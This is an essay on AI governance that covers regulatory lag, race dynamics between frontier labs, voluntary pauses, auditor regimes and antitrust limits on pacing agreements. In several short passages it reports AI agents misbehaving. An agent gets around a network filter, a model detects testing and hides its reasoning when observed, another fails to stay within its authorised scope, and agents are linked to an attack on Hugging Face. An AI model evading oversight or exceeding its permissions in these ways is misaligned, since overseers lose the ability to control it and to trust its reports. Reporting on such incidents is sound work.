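Regulators depend on the companies they regulate for information. A regulator could hardly have asked OpenAI about the message board its staff noticed in May, because nobody outside the company had heard of it. Even after release, evidence comes slowly. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites research that many risks of generative AI became apparent only once people were using it widely. Legislators who wait for good evidence will therefore usually act late.

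Opponents of a bill also have many chances to block it, and they need to succeed only once. A US federal bill normally needs a committee's approval, a majority in each chamber, the votes of 60 of 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites a tracker that lists more than 150 federal AI bills from the Congress of 2023 and 2024. None became a general law on frontier models.

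Once a law has passed, an agency often has to write the detailed rules. In *Multiple Challenges Lengthen OSHA's Standard Setting* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office examined 58 workplace safety and health standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. They took more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. OSHA is slow even by American standards, so seven years is a poor guess for other agencies. But if rules for AI took only half as long, the time horizon would double more than six times before the rules were finished, even on METR's slowest estimate of the doubling time.

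The European Union had a similar problem with its AI Act. When the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, it explained that technical standards were not ready and that some member states had not yet set up the authorities meant to enforce the law. Without a delay, companies would have had to comply before the requirements were spelled out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same weakness more generally, noting that some institutions struggle to build enough technical capacity to engage with AI research at all.

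The last cause is that a rule's definitions go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pretraining compute as its example of a regulatory measure that went wrong. A threshold on training compute misses the computation that a finished model uses to produce its answers, as Caputo warned, and it also catches less as training becomes more efficient. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 operations would need only 10^25 after about 27 months (8 × log₂ 10).

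The threshold would still cover the leading developers, because they keep training larger models, but it would miss those who reach the same dangerous ability two years later at a tenth of the cost.

### Delay that somebody chose

Some rules are late for other reasons. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a finished frontier AI bill. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill would have set strict standards by model size without adequately considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He signed SB 53 a year later. That delay resulted from his decision, and more staff or a better definition of "model" would not have shortened it much.

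The EU's postponement is harder to classify because the standards really were missing, but more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had also publicly asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. Lobbyists can also use unfinished work to argue for more delay. Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two auditing bills in 2026 partly because national and international AI standards were still being developed. Differing local rules do cost companies money, but some AI standard may always be unfinished, so a trade association could make this objection indefinitely.

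Blaming all such delays on the pacing problem hides the people who caused them. *Three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018) traces part of the worry about the pacing problem to technological determinism, the belief that technology develops regardless of what people choose. Government's slowness can then become a reason not to regulate. In an opinion piece for Townhall in November, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued that the White House Accord was better than years of rule-making by agencies that move much more slowly than AI. He is right that agencies are usually slow, but the accord is voluntary and does not supply the missing rule.

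### The case for waiting

Dickinson argues that law should not try to keep pace with technology, and that legal changes in response to it should be rare, modest and general. In his account, new technology produces wonder, then fear, then legislation, with examples from the printing press to the elevator and ChatGPT. Lawmakers who act while people are afraid have to guess how the technology will develop. They get help from the companies with the most at stake, so the rules tend to protect those companies from newcomers. The procedures for revising regulations are also so laborious that agencies avoid them and rely on informal guidance, which is less open to public control.

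His alternative is to rely on existing law. People injured by an AI system can sue for negligence, consumer law prohibits deceptive products, and fraud committed with a chatbot is still a crime. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline refused the refund the chatbot had described. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages under the existing law of negligent misrepresentation.

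This is a good argument against many AI bills, and lawmakers could avoid much trouble by first asking what a court would already do. The argument is weaker for frontier AI. SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so those duties add little cost for small companies. The largest companies may still have too much influence over the rules. OpenAI supported both of California's auditing laws, which might mean that the laws are sensible or that they will not burden OpenAI.

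Dickinson's history also relies on panics that look foolish in hindsight, and asbestos is a less reassuring case. Existing liability law applied to asbestos manufacturers all along, but the diseases took decades to appear. By the time Johns-Manville, the largest American manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, many victims were already ill or dead. The law Fairfield discusses can keep up with technology, but even he expects the gap to widen unless reform begins now.

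### Harms that a court cannot undo

Courts mostly act after an injury, which works if money can make up for the harm and the defendant can pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Insurance can reduce it, but only if insurers will sell cover on that scale.

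A court can also order someone to stop before any harm occurs, though judges are reluctant to do so based on a prediction. In 2008, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, asked the European Court of Human Rights to halt it because they feared it might destroy the Earth. The court refused an interim order, and a spokesperson said that a decision on the merits could take several years. The fear was groundless, but if it had been justified, a ruling years later would have come too late to prevent the harm.

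People who make this argument about AI are thinking of an engineered pandemic, or a system that humans cannot regain control of. Neither has happened, and the victims of the July attack on Hugging Face could repair the damage. People can also invoke irreversible harm to justify almost any rule, including a bad one that agencies then find hard to change. The argument gives legislators a reason to act early only on a short list of dangers for which there is some evidence and no adequate remedy afterwards, which excludes problems such as chatbots misquoting an airline's refund policy.

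### Thresholds and triggers that can change

One way to shorten the lag is to let an agency change a threshold without a new law. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which gives its developer extra duties. The Commission can amend that threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. These decisions are based on technical evidence about models, and a change can take months rather than the years needed for a new law.

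California gives its agency less power. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that Newsom convened after his veto, recommended thresholds that are "flexible and readily updated". Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology has to review the main definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes, which the legislature has to pass. An updatable threshold fails if the people who can update it don't, or if they update it to favor the companies that lobby them hardest. Most of the pressure will be to raise thresholds, because raising one frees some companies from duties, while lowering one creates opposition from the companies it newly covers.

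Another design ties duties to what a model can do. A regulator specifies a test, such as whether a model can break into well-defended computer systems, and the developer of any model that passes must take further precautions. The developer or an outside evaluator runs the test. In principle, such a rule adapts at once, because the test result triggers the duties without anyone having to amend the rule. Xinhua reports that OpenAI asked Congress in September for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements.

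*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) goes further, proposing to regulate according to how fast capabilities are rising across the industry. It borrows from Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, which let regulators demand more capital from banks when credit is growing quickly. Its "Capability Surge Index" would combine recent growth in an overall capability score for the most important labs, the dangerous-capability tests that models have passed, and the rate of improvement on standard tests of AI agents. Safety requirements would tighten during a surge and relax in calmer periods. Developers would find it harder to time releases around a moving threshold than to stay just under a fixed one.

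Both designs depend on good tests, but models can become too capable for a test to measure, as happened with METR's. An index built on such a test would then show little progress, and the rules would loosen even though the models had become more capable. A regulator could avoid this by not letting requirements fall automatically. Developers also hold most of the relevant test results, so a regulator enforcing a capability rule would depend on them unless it could order tests of its own.

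### Expiry dates and incident reports

A sunset clause makes a law lapse unless the legislature renews it by a set date, which puts the burden on people who want to keep the law. Ideally, the legislature reviews how the law has worked before deciding. The law can adapt only as often as it comes up for renewal. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, a five-year sunset clause would allow 15 doublings between decisions.

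Sunset clauses can also fail when they come up for renewal. Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act in 2001 and made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A deadlocked legislature could instead let a useful AI rule lapse because it couldn't agree on a replacement.

The EU AI Act also uses regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision while both learn how the rules apply. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) argues that a limited amount of legal uncertainty is useful because it leaves room to negotiate what a rule covers, but that legal certainty must remain the aim. The tension is worse for a frontier developer. A company that starts training a model in January would like to know which duties will apply when it finishes, but it cannot know this if the rules can change by June.

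Incident reporting gives regulators evidence sooner, though they still have to act on it. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The developer supplies the facts and makes the first judgment about whether an event counts.

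The definition may be too narrow for this. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack injured nobody. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue at length about whether OpenAI's agents met that description. With a broader definition, though, officials may have to find the serious cases among many trivial ones.

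*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which concerns AI in robots, separates three delays: the time before authorities notice a change, the time they take to respond, and the time before help reaches the people affected. Incident reporting shortens the first delay, but it can shorten the other two only if somebody has the staff and legal power to act. The paper proposes indicators for all three but does not yet include data on them, which is typical of this literature. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that good regulation is likely to depend more on a combination of reporting duties, evaluation standards and reviews than on one exhaustive statute, but this too is based on reasoning about regulatory design rather than on experience.

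### Licensed private auditors

If governments cannot hire enough experts, they could license private organisations that can. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of some risk. It would license private regulators that could show their methods achieve those outcomes, and every AI company covered by the law would have to buy services from one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

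Such a regulator could rewrite its tests in weeks and pay salaries that few governments can match, but it would also need customers. If an AI company can choose its regulator, it has a reason to choose a lenient one, and with only a handful of frontier developers, losing one client could ruin a strict regulator. Hadfield and Clark's design reduces how much officials must know about AI, but they must know more about the regulators and still have enough expertise to notice when one is too lenient.

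California adopted a much weaker version on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, from 1 January 2029 AB 1405 will require anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law to register with the state's Government Operations Agency. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial or other interest would probably impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who had an important role in the audited work at that company within the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports for at least ten years.

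SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of "independent verification organizations", and the same agency will set the criteria for them. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". Neither law requires AI companies to get an audit, although under one of them an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework" (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Companies may still assess themselves under these laws, but any outside examiner they use must be registered.

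Earlier drafts of SB 813 went further than the final law, in different ways. The 2025 version would have given civil immunity for harms caused by an AI system if a private body chosen by the Attorney General had certified it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Companies would have had a strong reason to seek certification and an equally strong one to look for a lenient certifier, while injured people would have lost the right to sue. A later version, which the California Assembly analysed, would have created a state commission to set minimum and advanced standards and develop procedures for suspending auditors. The final law includes neither the immunity nor the commission. Newsom's executive order of 18 September brought some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier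 companies, so California may yet strengthen its system.

There is little evidence that audits make AI safer. *The Moral Check* (2026) finds that organisations are good at measuring whether they have completed their paperwork, but that little evidence links the paperwork to less harm. It rates the evidence for human review, incident response and withdrawing a faulty model as strong for medical software but weak for frontier AI, where it says commercial competition overrides voluntary safeguards. These ratings are the paper's own and do not come from a trial.

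Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a good trial of private auditors in another field, pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) covers 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law already required such plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit, when the true readings were typically higher. For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some readings taken again as a check. In the second year they also paid these auditors for accuracy.

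Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less. California's independence rules cover many conflicts of interest, but they let the AI company decide whether to have an audit and whom to hire. Assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund would be a fairly cheap change. Checking their work would be harder, because experts still disagree about how to measure whether an AI model is safe, whereas a second inspector can take another reading from a chimney.

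## Why competing companies struggle to slow down alone

Until binding rules exist, the people who run frontier developers decide how fast to go. They choose when a training run starts, how many chips it gets and how much of the research to hand to AI agents. Amodei moved Anthropic's next pretraining run from November to January without needing outside permission. But chief executives rely on money and equipment that belong to others.

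Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market debut in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue, according to a critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Investors who read that warning have little reason to complain about a short delay, but they can sell their shares if a long one lets a rival overtake the company. Musk's SpaceXAI, then called xAI, raised $20 billion to speed up its work, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. OpenAI postponed its listing while it continued its safety efforts, AP reported.

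Spending on equipment is larger still. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, or about $2 billion a day. That was 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Nvidia alone sold $89 billion of data-centre products in the three months to late July, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). Epoch AI put the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts in September, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

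A late chip delivery or grid connection can delay a training run even when the company wants to move faster. Once the equipment is installed, its owner bears most of the cost whether or not it is used, which is a reason to keep training. But a developer that pauses training can still recover some of that cost by using the chips to serve customers.

### Two ways to describe the race

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The invented numbers below show how much each company values each outcome, counting profit, safety and anything else it cares about. A's number comes first.

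In a *prisoner's dilemma*, racing pays whatever the rival does:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. If B slows, A gets 5 by racing and only 4 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had slowed. Promising each other to slow down doesn't help, because each company still gains by breaking its promise.

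Now suppose that beating a rival who has slowed is worth 3 instead of 5, perhaps because the winner fears losing control of what it builds. This gives an *assurance game*:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now prefers to slow if B slows and to race if B races. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 4*p* to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. A should slow only if *p* is above two thirds. Even a company that wants to slow down will therefore race if it is only 60% sure that its rival will slow. More rivals make this harder. If A needs four other companies to slow and thinks each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all four slow is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, just below the two-thirds threshold.

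Letting companies check on one another may be enough to get them to slow down in an assurance game, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires a penalty for racing. With these numbers, a fine worth more than 1 point would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and a fine worth more than 2 would make slowing the best choice whatever the rival did.

The companies' statements sound like an assurance game. In June, Anthropic favoured a pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026). In November, OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would say much the same, since it too would like its rivals to slow down.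 Even support for a law that binds everyone proves little about which game they are in, because in both tables the companies prefer slowing together to racing together.

Better evidence would come from a company that could verify its rivals had slowed and was still legally free to race. Holding back would fit the assurance game, and speeding up would fit the prisoner's dilemma. No such case occurred in 2026. Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, about six weeks after OpenAI announced a pause in training, but it had probably begun work on them much earlier and could not verify how much of its training OpenAI had stopped.

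### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race in which each team chooses how much safety to give up, rather than only whether to race or slow down. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, so more safety slows a team down. The AI is safe with probability equal to the winning team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

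A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the other teams. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad to it as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a level slightly below *s* − Δ. Winning this way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The runner-up therefore does better by overtaking if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader can prevent this by limiting its safety level to Δ/*e*, or to the maximum of 1 if Δ/*e* is higher than that. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25 and accepts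 a 75% chance of disaster. With the same lead and enmity of 0.2, it could take every precaution and still win.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*ne*), again up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with μ and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% without this knowledge and 67% if the teams know all the capabilities. For five teams, it is 80% and 83%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that more teams and more enmity can make disaster more likely, especially when cutting corners matters more than skill. They were surprised to find that knowing capabilities also adds to the danger, because a leading team that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

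These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not estimates for real AI. The model has one race and one winner, and the teams cannot stop, make agreements or inspect one another. Still, the model's most dangerous case is a close race, and Amodei, in a passage Lotz quotes, wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

The result about information is compatible with the assurance game, where checking on rivals helps, because the two concern different information. OpenAI has promised to publish its perplexity results, which would help rivals judge how close the race is. The model gives a reason to worry about publishing those results, but not about an inspector inside OpenAI who could tell rivals whether it was keeping its safety promises.

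### The price of a pause when AI does the research

If OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would gain about a month on it. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that a pause will set a company back further as AI takes over the research. A company whose AI could do all the research might run thousands of copies around the clock and get several months' work done while a rival paused for one month.

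The faster a rival's research moves, the further behind a company falls when it pauses. If the rival works at three times today's speed, it makes three months of progress at today's rate during a one-month pause. METR estimated that Anthropic was moving at 1.9 times its old speed. During a six-week delay, a rival moving that fast would make about 11 weeks of progress at its old rate. With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, it would make about 8 to 18 weeks of progress.

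The rival may also speed up during the pause. Suppose two companies are both working at twice today's speed and one stops for a month. The other finishes a better model and uses it for research, gradually reaching three times today's speed. It makes about two and a half months of progress at today's pace during that month. When the first company restarts at its old speed, it falls behind by another month of such progress every month until it has an equally good AI researcher. Without automated research, the gap would have stopped growing when the pause ended.

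This exaggerates how far most real pauses would set a company back. Anthropic kept smaller research projects going during its delay, which will make up some of the lost time. A paused company can also learn from what others publish. Thousands of AI researchers would still need chips for their experiments, so ten times as much research labour need not produce ten times the progress.

By this calculation, a pause sets a company back least before AI does much of the research. Amodei argues that a pause would also have achieved little then. He wrote that models in 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, but these models already speed up the work of any competitor that doesn't pause.

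### What the companies did in 2026

Companies did hold back work on their own during the year. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic withheld Mythos between February and June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

In August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, for two weeks. OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

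OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Rodriguez says its outside testers had told the company they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. About half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, and it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent got around a network filter. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI later said the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost".

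Anthropic's November delay went further in some ways, since Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. He wanted stronger protection for the model's weights and better alignment first. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. Anthropic now trains and runs its most sensitive models on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

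Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. This limits the feedback that makes pausing such a disadvantage. But if only Anthropic waits, its rivals gain two weeks with every generation of models.

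Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and the company decides when its safety work is good enough for training to start. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock market filing on 26 October. The November announcement was therefore less of a surprise, but the filing makes the delay more credible because a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Investors evidently didn't panic, but the rise doesn't show that they liked the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

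Companies have sometimes paused, which a simple prisoner's dilemma would not predict, but the record doesn't show that they would give up much for everyone's safety. A company has selfish reasons to pause when its own model is hard to control or its weights are easy to steal, since it would face the lawsuits and lose its most valuable property. Most of these pauses lasted weeks and followed an incident or a worrying test, and each company decided for itself when to resume. They are little evidence of whether a company would wait a year while a rival kept going.

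### Promises that depend on rivals

The companies' written policies allow for this pressure. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has let it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. Rodriguez leaves out these conditions when he sums up the policy as permission to cut corners when others do, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met all four. The clause may change, since Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack.

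Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised that the company would stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model predicts about the same behaviour, since only a team with a comfortable lead can take full safety precautions without falling behind. Anthropic described the race as close, so its policy no longer promised a delay like the one it made in November.

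OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both make sense for a company that fears being the only one to hold back. Together, however, they allow one company's actions to weaken another's precautions. A careless release by a competitor could give OpenAI a reason to relax its safeguards, and a rival that catches up could remove Anthropic's reason to pause.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September plan was meant to get around this problem. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if companies used the time well. They would work on alignment, interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), testing and running their operations more carefully, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

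The first step is to place outside evaluators inside each frontier company, with the kind of access employees have. AP reported that they would have offices, badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else and had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. In the assurance game, evaluators could make each company more confident that the others had slowed.

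In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, says they might limit training compute, the kinds of training runs they carry out, or the use of AI to improve AI. They might also agree that a model with a certain dangerous ability must pass certain alignment tests before anyone develops it further. Amodei preferred regulation to a voluntary agreement because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. But he expected laws to take time, and wanted companies to set standards together in the meantime.

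The third step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, especially China's, starting with a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses. Agreeing to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement would be much harder, and agreeing to a full slowdown would be hardest. Until then, he wanted to keep advanced chips from China to protect the American lead.

His November sequel relied more on law. He proposed that every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and that regulators be able to extend the wait. If all the companies wait, none falls far behind the others. OpenAI's statement of the same day proposed limits that the laboratories would agree among themselves and gave governments no specific role, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

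Amodei also defended what he calls a "race to the top", in which a successful company gets others to copy its safety practices. He says recruits tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and those companies then become interested in the practices too. He admitted that leading gives a company more influence over others but "also accelerates the field". thezvi thinks this is a bad trade-off, because Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and its best practices are still far from adequate.

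### Replies to the plan

Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too. He welcomed a federal framework, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before dealing with safety. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk agreed with Amodei in general, but said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would slow releases but not development, which is much less than Amodei asked for.

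Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example shows that a company can on its own hold back an unsafe product, but it doesn't address Amodei's worry that companies may develop models faster than anyone can make them safe, even if each company releases its models responsibly.

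Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei was sincere but argued that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing. Karpf also rejected the comparison with banks, whose supervisors have power because the government put them there and can impose heavy fines. He predicted that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company, while those who earn as much as the engineers will depend on the same investors. He expected something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed. The Gujarat trial of pollution auditors supports his worry about who pays the evaluators.

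The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. That is enough to pay competitive salaries, but the money comes from the company being evaluated. Karpf's criticism is weaker against the November proposals, which would supply much of the state backing that Karpf found missing. In them, Amodei asked for compulsory audits by the government or by firms it authorises, with power to stop training.

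Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, welcomed the appeal but wanted governments to call the slowdown, which would remove the suspicion that companies were acting for their own benefit. She would use the slowdown to build public institutions with enough experts to oversee AI. She noted that an executive order from Trump asks companies to give the government access to models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. She doubted that officials could assess the models that quickly without far more expertise.

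### Whether antitrust law forbids an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal *per se*, without asking whether the agreement did any good. These include price fixing and "naked" limits on output, which serve no purpose except to reduce competition. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

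Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing to produce better models more slowly. If the court called it a naked restraint, a safety motive would probably not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their agreement not to bid against one another on price by arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too unsafe to allow.

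Companies have a much better antitrust case if they share safety research but set their own timetables than if they agree to slow down. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures some protection. Courts judge them under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government face lower damages. But the Act was written for joint research, and it gives little protection to companies that agree to cut back their separate research.

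Most of the antitrust experts questioned in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the enforcement agencies. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Such a letter reduces the legal risk but doesn't remove it, because state attorneys general and private companies can still sue. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that hurt competitors.

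Amodei wanted the government to mediate between companies or waive antitrust restrictions. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes resistance from lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies, who worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. A narrow waiver could reduce that risk by covering only specific safety limits and excluding prices, customers and sales.

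Antitrust law explains less of the companies' difficulty than they sometimes suggest. Each company can slow down alone, admit inspectors and publish its safety results without an antitrust waiver. The companies can also lobby together for a law that slows them all, because the Supreme Court has long protected joint appeals to government from antitrust claims. But they cannot safely agree among themselves on how fast to improve their models. If Congress required every frontier developer to wait 90 days, the companies would be obeying a statute and would not need an agreement with one another.

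## Which public authorities can slow or stop AI development

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring frontier developers to wait. American officials do have older powers from Congress over exports, government purchasing and deceptive business practices. In June, they used export law to cut off all users' access to two frontier models. No US authority is known to have ordered a company to stop training a model, and it is doubtful that any could without a new statute.

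### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone exports certain goods, software or technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security usually writes the detailed rules in public, but it can also impose a licence requirement on a company immediately, without notice or comment, by sending it an "is informed" letter. Commerce has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

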